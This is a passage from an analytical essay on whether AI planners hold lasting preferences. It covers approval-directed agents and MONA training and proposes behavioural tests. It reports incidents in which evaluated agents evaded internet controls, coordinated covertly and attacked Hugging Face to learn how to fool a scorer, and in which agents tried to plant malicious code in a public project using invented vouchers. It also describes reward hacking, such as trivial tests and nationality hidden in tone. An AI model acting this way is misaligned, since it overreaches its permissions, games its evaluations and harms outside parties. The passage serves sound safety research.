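All of this work assumes that a computation does no harm beyond using up resources, and *Learning to select computations* says explicitly that its computations "have no external effects". *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) likewise distinguishes between information that comes from outside and information gained by thinking. The distinction does not hold for planners that use tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) notes that agents operating software through its graphical interface may have to interact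 with the environment to get an observation, and that one tool may both return information and carry out actions. Deciding whether to use such a tool therefore has to take into account its effects on other people, which developers are much less able to measure than processor time.

A trained network can behave as if it had done these calculations without doing any of them. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than making the original decision. They suggest looking for the program that performs best on the available machine, since designers control the program. Training searches over programs in a similar way, so it can produce a network that habitually looks things up, or one that breaks into cameras if that works and nothing penalizes it.

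Commercial pressure may push in the same direction. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs limited to pure computation will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act on their own. In the clinic example, a planner that can't check anything gives up 0.08, or 80 deliveries in every thousand. That loss is significant, but a yes or no from the bridge office is enough to avoid it. An open internet connection would give the planner far more access than it needs. Gwern's argument is more convincing for scientific research, where nobody knows in advance which questions the planner will need to ask.

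### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an AI agent must break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the agents gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models got around controls intended to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

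The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

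The trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the proof without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the proof. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the program worked.

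OpenAI had not used such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the proof they already had. The information they sought had no value to them, but a planner estimates the value of information with its own world model, and their model was wrong about the scorer.

Early reports had suggested a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are approximate, because an AI model made the classifications and the team didn't have time to check them carefully. The team also had to rely on AI to read most of the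 roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. The two motives are also hard to separate, because an agent might have wanted other agents' records to learn about the scorer.

The attack roughly fits the calculation for the bridge. If a planner's best plan already has a 0.99 chance of success, information can raise that chance by at most 0.01. If its best plan has no chance, information could raise it by as much as 1, so even a small chance of learning something useful can justify a large effort. This would explain why impossible tasks led to such extreme behavior. The agents were not calculating precisely, though. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting to share.

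Some of the agents' actions can't have been for their own scores. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. Others left programs running to report what the scorer did after they submitted their work, although they expected to be shut down by then. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic. Drexler expected training to remove the habit of pursuing benefits that come after a task ends, but these agents did pursue them. This may be because developers had trained them to collaborate in some situations, and they took messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators about this training, but the investigation did not cover how the behavior arose.

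### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem on 28 July, while comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

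Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, which included inventing people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of harm, but wrote that several cases had come close to causing it.

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to AISI, the agents acted this way to complete the task. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe the task couldn't be solved within its intended limits. These mistakes can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went beyond those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

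AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the simulation would have been wrong about where its task ended. The maintainer is affected the same way whether or not the agent knew, but the difference matters a good deal to the question of preferences, since an agent can't be said to disregard real people if it doesn't know they are there.

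### Bounded tasks with unbounded effects

These incidents count against the expectation that a bounded task will keep a system's effects within bounds. Every agent had a specific target and a limited budget, and the ExploitGym instructions included a warning that any method except the intended one would fail. The agents' actions still affected companies and people unconnected to the tests. The agents also pursued subgoals of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Of the 100 agents in the METR sample, 66 showed an interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

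Yudkowsky and Soares would add that developers won't stop at systems that only give advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website, argues that companies are making AIs more agentic because customers want it.

Drexler can reply that nobody had asked these systems for a plan. OpenAI and AISI had told them to break into something and given them tools for doing so. Many of the systems in the OpenAI tests could keep working for days, and both organizations had relaxed their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's product guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The systems' aim may also have been bounded, even though the effects were unbounded. OpenAI first described the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and later called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned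 tasks". Both descriptions can be true of agents that wanted a passing score and didn't care whether they earned it the way their developers intended.

An agent that pursues a score until its run ends has a preference in the second sense, but perhaps not a lasting one. Researchers at OpenAI told the METR team that models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, so the habit carried over from one run to another. But models can repeatedly use the same means without preferring the same outcome, and only tests across different requests could show whether these models had such a preference. The agents' willingness to help one another after their own runs had ended fits Drexler's view less well, since they were acting for something beyond those runs.

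Neither incident involved a system that could only compute and return a plan. The OpenAI agents came closest, because they weren't supposed to have internet access. They had permission to install software from an internal service, and that service let them leave messages for one another. A developer who wants to confine a planner therefore has to know everything each connection allows, including uses it wasn't meant for.

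Neither investigation made the comparison needed to provide evidence about plan-only systems. Researchers could give the same model the same problems, ask only for a plan, and vary whether it had no sources, a recorded copy of the sources, or live sources. They could also vary how much a missing fact was worth and include some problems with no solution. If the model searched the recording, reported which facts were still missing and stopped, even when a missing fact was worth a lot, the behavior in July would look like a product of the tools and the instruction to act. If it kept trying to reach sources outside the recording, or filled its reports with arguments for connecting it to the bridge's cameras, then asking only for a plan would not have removed the problem.

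## Scoring plans by approval instead of outcome

The clinic's planner recommends closing the road because it scores plans only by whether the supplies arrive. Developers could instead score each plan by how much a particular person would approve of it. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2014. His essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh doesn't usually have to give them. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and developers can define the rating as what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with help from assistants and powerful computers.

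For a planner, the two kinds of score look like this:

```
outcome-scored:      argmax over p in P of  Σ_o  M(o | p) × S(o)
approval-directed:   argmax over p in P of  Σ_v  J(v | p) × v
```

Here v is a rating between 0 and 1, and J(v | p) is the probability that the judge would give plan p that rating after considering it. Christiano's later Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction* states the objective as maximizing V(a), which is how good the operator would consider action a "upon reflection". It adds that formally defining V would require formal definitions of the operator and of reflection.

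Approval-directed search needs a world model that predicts a person's opinion of a plan instead of the plan's results. The model has to predict what she would notice and how she would weigh it, and it needs information about roads only as far as that helps predict her rating. She also sees the plan itself, so she can rate two plans with the same outcome differently, for example because one of them breaks the law.

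Suppose the dispatcher is the judge. The planner expects these ratings:

| Plan | Chance that the supplies arrive | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Main road, closed to other traffic | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Main road, with "traffic coordination" | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With only the first three plans, the planner selects the bridge, and nobody has to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a closure. The fourth plan also closes the road, but its description says that the authorities will coordinate traffic until the truck has passed. The dispatcher likes this description, so the planner selects the fourth plan.

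She would presumably give the fourth plan 0.05 if she asked what "coordination" meant. If the probability that she would ask is d, the plan's expected rating is 0.97 − 0.92 × d, which falls below the bridge's when d exceeds about 0.08. A planner that predicts her well will therefore avoid the trick even if she would usually miss it. But if the developers define the rating as her opinion after a quick glance, d may be close to zero.

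### A judge who thinks about consequences

In the Arbital essay, Christiano writes that Hugh, the judge, should give an action a higher rating than another if he expects it to have better consequences. Christiano also shows that the size of the ratings matters. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

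Christiano offers two remedies. Hugh could approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, or Hugh's ratings could reflect what is at stake. For instance, if Hugh gives 0.995 to needless caution and 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, staying off has an expected rating of just over 0.995 and Arthur stays off. These ratings contain information about how bad a collapse would be.

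This supports the objection that approval moves consequentialist reasoning to the judge without removing it. If the judge rates plans only by the outcomes she predicts, we can write her rating as:

```
rating of p  =  Σ_o  M_J(o | p) × S_J(o)
```

M_J is the judge's model of the world, and S_J is how she values outcomes. This is outcome-scored search with her predictions replacing the planner's model and her values replacing the request.

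A plan's score depends only on the consequences that the judge foresees, even if the planner can predict more. The planner therefore has no reason to choose a plan for a purpose that the judge can't see, but it also passes over good plans whose merits she can't see. Christiano accepts that the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions, and notes that a chess-playing Arthur (the planner) would make the moves that Hugh (the judge) thinks are good.

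Christiano has several ideas for raising this limit. Hugh could judge small decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine next, and leave the choice of move to the program. Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, who would then judge a more capable agent. This requires each overseer to recognize whether the next one is better. An ordinary dispatcher with an afternoon to think can probably judge plans for deliveries to a clinic well enough. But Yudkowsky's argument is about plans too complicated for people to check, and for those the whole proposal depends on the chain of overseers. Christiano was only "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents would generally be as useful as goal-directed ones.

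### Learning what people approve of

To supply J, Drexler suggests in section 22 of his 2019 report that developers train models of human approval on existing records of how people respond to what others do. He lists news, fiction, court records, advice columns, sitcoms and moral philosophy among the sources. Developers could also invite the public to invent difficult cases that fool the model, then train it on the mistakes. He thinks such models could help Christiano's agents generalize from a few indications of approval to unfamiliar situations.

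Drexler mostly uses approval to screen plans and other measures to rank them. In the design system he describes in section 26, the approval model keeps the search from overlooking things people care about, adds standard features they would expect, and drops options with predictable and seriously unwelcome side effects. The clinic's developers could do something similar by discarding every plan with a predicted approval below 0.50 and ranking the rest by the chance of arrival. The undisguised closure would fail this screen, while the fourth plan would pass and rank first for chance of arrival.

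Drexler partly answers this by distinguishing predicting events from predicting what people would think of them. Developers could have the approval model score the events that the world model predicts, such as a closed road and a delayed ambulance, without giving it the planner's description. Calling the closure "coordination" would then not affect the score. As Drexler acknowledges, this can't catch consequences that nobody predicts, but it can catch perverse plans whose harmful effects are predicted.

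Drexler also expects a model to be better at predicting what would concern people than whether they would approve. If the model predicts that a plan would raise concern but is unsure about approval, the system can ask a person. For example, it might call the dispatcher about a plan that involves the police and the main road, even if the plan's predicted rating is 0.97. Drexler thinks defining approval may be fairly easy for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where people also disagree.

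### Rewarding one step at a time

Christiano described how an agent should choose its actions, but developers who train a network set only the rewards. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned approval into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its developers would not want, especially hacks that need two or more steps.

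At each step i, the two kinds of training strengthen actions that maximize different things:

```
ordinary reinforcement learning:   r_i  +  expected sum of later rewards
MONA:                              r_i  +  A_i
```

The immediate reward is r_i. A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and it is the only part of the reward that accounts for later steps. She must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In practice, developers run the system through the whole task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and apply the usual training update.

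Suppose the clinic's planner sends two messages a morning. The first either asks the dispatcher for road reports or asks her to sign a general authority for "traffic measures". The second gives the route, and can close the road only if she has signed. With invented rewards:

| First message | Reward for the first message, including approval | Reward for the second message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
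| Ask for road reports | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Ask for a general authority | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.54 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, so it trains the planner to ask for the authority. MONA uses only the first reward when it trains the planner on the first message, so it trains the planner to ask for road reports. MONA wouldn't stop the planner from closing the road in the second message if the dispatcher had already signed the authority for some other reason.

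Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the state, reward and approval at that step but not at later steps, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them at later steps too.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each comparison. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model.

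In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote varied tests and a program that sorted the list. Averaged over ten runs of each method, it got a lower reward than the other model but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect on a model trying to do well.

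In the second environment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor almost never found a mention of nationality in its summaries, because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities than for others. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

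The monitor may not be the reason the ordinary model hid its reasoning. When the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favored mentioning nationality, the model still conveyed nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect two rewards. The team varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Agents that optimized only one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in a single box, while agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera. When the team added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon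 to do the task well, but even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The team also trained neural networks on this grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often they hacked from the data that the team had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
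| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original data contain and are not an independent replication. The third row comes from Heath's own experiments. He replaced exact approval, which the team had calculated from a policy that already did the task properly, with two simple classifiers. The reward was the difference between the classifier that predicted intended behaviour and the one that predicted hacking. The agent didn't hack, but it also mostly failed at the task, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most set-ups only once. These results don't show whether learned approval would keep an agent safe once it became competent.

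MONA's other drawback is harder to measure on small tasks. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it. They also prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval is ideal, and does at least as well as an expert if approval is based on how well that expert would be expected to do after each action. The second result is more useful, because an overseer who could give ideal approval would already know how good every move was.

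In January 2025, the team thought that the risks from current systems were too limited to justify these drawbacks. That judgement is harder to defend since the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took many steps to learn how to fool a scoring program. Nobody has tested whether agents trained with MONA would have behaved differently.

### Letting real results into the rating

It matters whether the judge predicts a plan's consequences or observes them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. Instead of asking a rater about each summary, they gave it to a separate copy of the model that they didn't train, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. Although training was still limited to one step, the summarizing model learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the tone influenced the other copy's decision.

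The team lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The judge predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She approves only of plans she could complete |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the system carries on | She misses good plans she can't understand |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The market may foresee that a hidden hack will pay |
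| She finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulator, and sees the result | The system may nudge her into completing a hack |
| The system finishes the task in a simulator | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| She uses the real result | This is ordinary training |

The objection about consequentialist judges is therefore much stronger against the lower rows. In the first two rows, the planner can benefit only from consequences the judge expects, while in the last it can benefit from anything that raises the final reward, whether or not the judge understands why. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, but they have not tested the whole range in a realistic setting.

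The third row is awkward for the kind of planner Yudkowsky has in mind. If a plan is too complicated for the dispatcher to judge, she would naturally ask a more powerful system to judge it. She then has to trust that system's reasons for expecting the plan to score well.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Any approval model will sometimes give a bad plan a high rating. Suppose it makes this mistake with one harmful plan in 1,000, independently for each plan, and that the mistaken rating is higher than that of any honest plan. The chance that the search finds at least one of these mistakes depends on how many harmful plans it considers:

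| Harmful plans considered | Chance of at least one mistaken top rating |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Real errors aren't independent, since a model misled by "coordination" once will probably be misled by it again. But the search keeps whichever plan has the highest rating, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time can still approve a harmful plan nearly every morning. Heath cites related work by Gao and colleagues, who found that as they optimized a system harder against a learned reward model, the system's quality by a better standard first improved and then declined.

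MONA doesn't solve this problem. The fourth clinic plan fools the dispatcher in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent single-step hacks. They argue that these are often easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. That helps when the planner submits a plan as a series of small decisions, but much less when it submits the whole plan at once.

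Christiano responds by applying approval inside the search as well. Arthur would take each internal step because Hugh would approve of it, rather than because it leads to a high final rating. The dispatcher would surely disapprove of a step such as "try other names for the closure until the rating goes up". This rules out deliberate attempts to exploit her mistakes, but a generator could still produce the misleading phrase by chance, and the selection step would then keep it. Christiano also accepts that approval can't govern every operation, because working out whether Hugh would approve of one takes further operations.

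He also argues that approval fails gracefully. He expects that if an apathetic Hugh rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly and people will soon notice. This seems right for a weak search, but a strong search would return whichever plan looked best at a glance, which might be very harmful. Approval still has an advantage over a mistaken goal. Once the dispatcher works out what "coordination" means, the planner will use her new rating, and defending the old one would not raise a plan's score.

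### Coming to want approval

That advantage disappears if the planner's goal is to bring about high ratings. Such a system might frighten the dispatcher, flatter her or have someone more generous replace her. The approval-directed formula doesn't call for any of this, because it compares plans by the rating a specified judge would give each one, not by how many high ratings will follow.

Christiano warned that training might still produce the wrong kind of system, because agents that maximize reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere. He expected that if developers search among networks without understanding their internals, they will get one optimized for whatever measure of approval they used. He also thought an agent might reason in a goal-directed way internally to predict its overseer. He considered whether people can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent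 that doesn't reason this way to be probably the most important question for further research.

MONA reduces the danger by never rewarding an action for the approval that later actions receive. A planner that used today's message to win the dispatcher's affection would gain nothing from her generosity tomorrow. In Camera Dropbox, MONA also removed an existing habit. A network that began by always blocking the camera learned to push in one box instead. But MONA still rewards an action that pleases or misleads the judge right away. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model with a "character" from other training may pursue hacks that MONA doesn't encourage. Their experiments measured hacking on three tasks and did not test whether the agents sought approval in other situations.

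### Whose preferences guide the plan

Approval-directed evaluation still depends on preferences over world states, but the judge's preferences guide the plan in place of a score written into the request. When the dispatcher rejects the closure because it would delay an ambulance, her ranking of how the morning might go determines what the planner recommends. The planner only needs to represent that ranking accurately, as an interpreter can convey an opinion without sharing it.

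This makes the planner easier to redirect than one with a fixed goal. If the dispatcher decides during a flood that closures are acceptable, the planner should predict higher ratings for plans that include them. Christiano regards this as a strength, and adds that the judge also determines whether the agent stays approval-directed, by approving or disapproving of changes to how it makes decisions. A careless judge could therefore approve a change that made the planner no longer approval-directed.

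A trained approval model is less flexible than a person. If the developers use the same one for every request, it will rank predicted events the same way for the clinic, the parade and every other user, whatever they want. The combined system then has something close to a lasting preference, like the term k × L(o) in a planner that refuses harmful requests. Until someone retrains or removes the model, the plans will follow the preferences of whoever supplied its training data, with any errors the model made in learning them.

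## How behaviour could reveal preferences, and what tests have found

Developers can read a planner's score if they wrote it by hand, but if training produced the planner, they have to infer its preferences from what it does. Soares proposed in 2023 that an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares wrote that nobody would normally think a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start talking that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

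### Two machines that paint things blue

Even when a system is very persistent, observers may be unsure which outcome it is pursuing. In an older online discussion, two hypothetical machines go around painting everything blue. Someone then installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and carries on. The first machine was apparently maximizing how many things look blue to people, which observers could not have learned by watching it paint.

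The participant who proposed the example thought it natural to say that the flexible machine has a goal, but wasn't sure about the other machine. Someone else replied that "preference" is only a convenient summary of a system's effects, and that we can draw the system's boundary wherever we like. On this view, it hardly matters whether an AI prefers to surround the Sun with solar collectors or prefers to do so only if there is a Sun. The first participant answered that it does matter, because in a world without a Sun, only an AI with the unconditional preference would try to make one. This answer is convincing wherever someone can create a situation where the two preferences lead to different actions.

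The clinic's planner offers a similar choice of explanations. Suppose the clinic counts a delivery as complete when someone signs a receipt:

| What guides the planner | Ordinary morning | Bridge closed | Someone offers to sign the receipt in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of recommending the bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge |
| Getting supplies to the clinic | Bridge | Main road | Bridge |
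| Getting a signed receipt | Bridge | Main road | Sign it now |

Only unusual mornings would distinguish between these explanations, and two would be enough. Testers therefore have to think of the rival explanations before they design the test.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) formalises this idea. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because its size would be the same if the pipe were wider.

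Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore finds the cheese with this probability:

```
0.75 × 0.9  +  0.25 × 0.1  =  0.70
```

A mouse that goes left finds the cheese with probability 0.30. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left. Reversing the effect of the ice should also make it switch.

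Suppose a further experiment gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it probably likes one of the squares for its own sake.

A planner's report affects the world through its reader, so the equivalent experiment is to change what the reader does. Suppose testers tell the clinic's planner that a machine will carry out its top plan without reading the explanation. A planner that only compares plans inside its model will return the same plan. A planner that had been calling the bridge unsafe to frighten the dispatcher will no longer have a reason to lie. If the planner makes false claims only when a person will read the report, it is probably choosing its words for their effect. Testers should count false statements, not just differences in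 style, because an honest planner may also explain more to a person.

Under Kenton and colleagues' criterion, a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together do count. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because they would need retraining to respond to such a change. A planner that can read about the change in its next request can adapt immediately. This is evidence that it reasons about consequences, but it doesn't show that it keeps a goal between requests.

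### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number for how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal, compared with guessing at random. For one choice among n options, the measure is:

```
goal-directedness  =  max over β of  Σ_d  π(d) × [ log q_β(d) − log(1/n) ]

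q_β(d)  =  exp(β × U(d))  /  Σ_d'  exp(β × U(d'))
```

Here π(d) is how often the system chooses option d, U(d) is how well that option serves the suspected goal, and q_β(d) is the observer's prediction of π(d). β describes how reliably the system picks better options. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so a system that often chooses badly can still count as goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, with U equal to 1 or −1, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, which corresponds to β = log 2:

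```
0.8 × log 0.8  +  0.2 × log 0.2  −  log 0.5  =  −0.50 + 0.69  =  0.19
```

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects deliberate avoidance as well as pursuit. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because each one can add evidence that the behaviour isn't an accident.

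The measure depends heavily on which variables the observer tracks. If U can be any ranking of a system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with Shah's twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. If the observer overlooks the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be much too low. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, which might be impractical for large systems.

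In one of their experiments, an agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When the team enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best policy became less directed towards the true goal, because it was easier to succeed by accident. But the policy still appeared strongly directed towards the nearest goal squares, so an observer who didn't know the true goal might conclude that the agent cared only about those squares.

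MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome. This helps detect distant goals, because a planner trying to influence what happens next week through the dispatcher's decisions today should leave evidence in those decisions. But it also makes it harder to tell whether influencing her is the planner's aim or only a means.

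Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The observer would have to test a different goal for each answer. They also note that adding a second mouse, whose choices depend on the first mouse's, can make the calculation intractable.

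These are good reasons not to treat a score of 0.19 as a fact about the mouse, like its weight. They are weaker objections to experiments that compare two specific explanations. An experimenter can test whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese by replacing the cheese and watching what the mouse does. Similarly, the clinic doesn't need a complete theory of goals to find out whether its planner gives worse advice when good advice would delay a delivery.

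### Four tests for a planner

For a planner with a lasting preference, the score of an outcome was S + k × L, where S comes from the request and L is what the planner itself favours. Testers can look for k by offering plans that are worse for the request but better for L. Suppose one plan scores higher on the request by a gap g, and the other brings about something the planner is suspected of wanting, which raises L from 0 to 1:

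```
planner chooses the worse plan   ⇔   k > g
```

If the planner accepts losses of 0.01 and 0.03 but refuses a loss of 0.05, k is between 0.03 and 0.05. If it refuses even a loss of 0.01, its preference for that particular thing is weak or absent, provided it understood the offer and wasn't hiding anything. Four tests apply this reasoning to different parts of the dispute.

One test is to swap the goal, as Christiano suggests, by asking for Y after asking for X. Testers should include goals that conflict with the suspected preference and check separately whether the planner has the skills for each goal. Otherwise, a planner that knows more about roads than about parades might seem to dislike parades.

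**Testers can offer the planner a gain that arrives after the episode.** Suppose the request says that only today's delivery counts. The planner can recommend the bridge, which has a 0.90 chance of success, or a route with a 0.88 chance that passes an office where the driver can arrange more processors for the planner tomorrow. A planner that serves only the request will recommend the bridge and forgo the processors. The gain should not be something the clinic would also like, such as a permit to use bus lanes next week. If a planner accepted that, testers couldn't tell whether it had its own aim or was guessing what the clinic really wanted.

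Testers can check whether a planner tries to influence later requests by offering it two equally accurate ways to word its report. They also give it records suggesting that one wording leads dispatchers to make easier requests the next day. A planner that scores each episode separately has no reason to favour either wording. Testers can then reverse the records, so that the other wording appears to lead to easier requests. A planner that switches wording with each reversal is choosing for the influence, whereas one that keeps the same wording may just favour that wording for its own sake.

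**Testers can change what is scored.** They can repeat the bus-lane offer, first counting only today's delivery and then the whole week's deliveries. A planner that takes its goal from the request should refuse the permit when only today counts and accept it when the whole week does. This is better evidence than a refusal alone because it also shows that the planner understands the permit's value. Testers can also count signed receipts and see whether the planner recommends forging them.

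The three positions lead to different expectations. The table infers them from each side's arguments:

| Test | Yudkowsky and Soares, for planners that can solve hard, long tasks | Drexler, for planners developed for bounded tasks | Christiano, for planners trained to get high reward in many situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the goal | Some advice serves a target that nobody requested | Advice serves the new goal | Advice mostly serves the new goal |
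| Later gain | Accepts if it helps with its own target | Refuses | Accepts if it means more reward |
| Influence over the next request | Uses it | Doesn't use it | Uses it if training rewarded similar influence |
| Move the boundary | Keeps pursuing the same target | Follows the boundary | May pursue whatever is counted, including forged receipts |

A planner that passed all four tests would support Drexler's claim about preferences, but it wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's concern that the plans themselves are lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable planner to pass on purpose, so a pass would be weak evidence against their view. Failures would be more informative, and so would a steady increase in failures as planners become better at long tasks.

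### Consistent answers about the state of the world

Researchers have run parts of these tests on language models, including whether a model's choices fit a stable ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as an AI gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed 23 models a pair of these descriptions and asked which state the model would prefer. They also reversed the order of the options to allow for models that favour whichever comes first.

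The team then fitted a utility to each outcome. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated utilities as varying around an average:

```
P(model chooses x over y)  =  Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / sqrt(σ_x² + σ_y²) )
```

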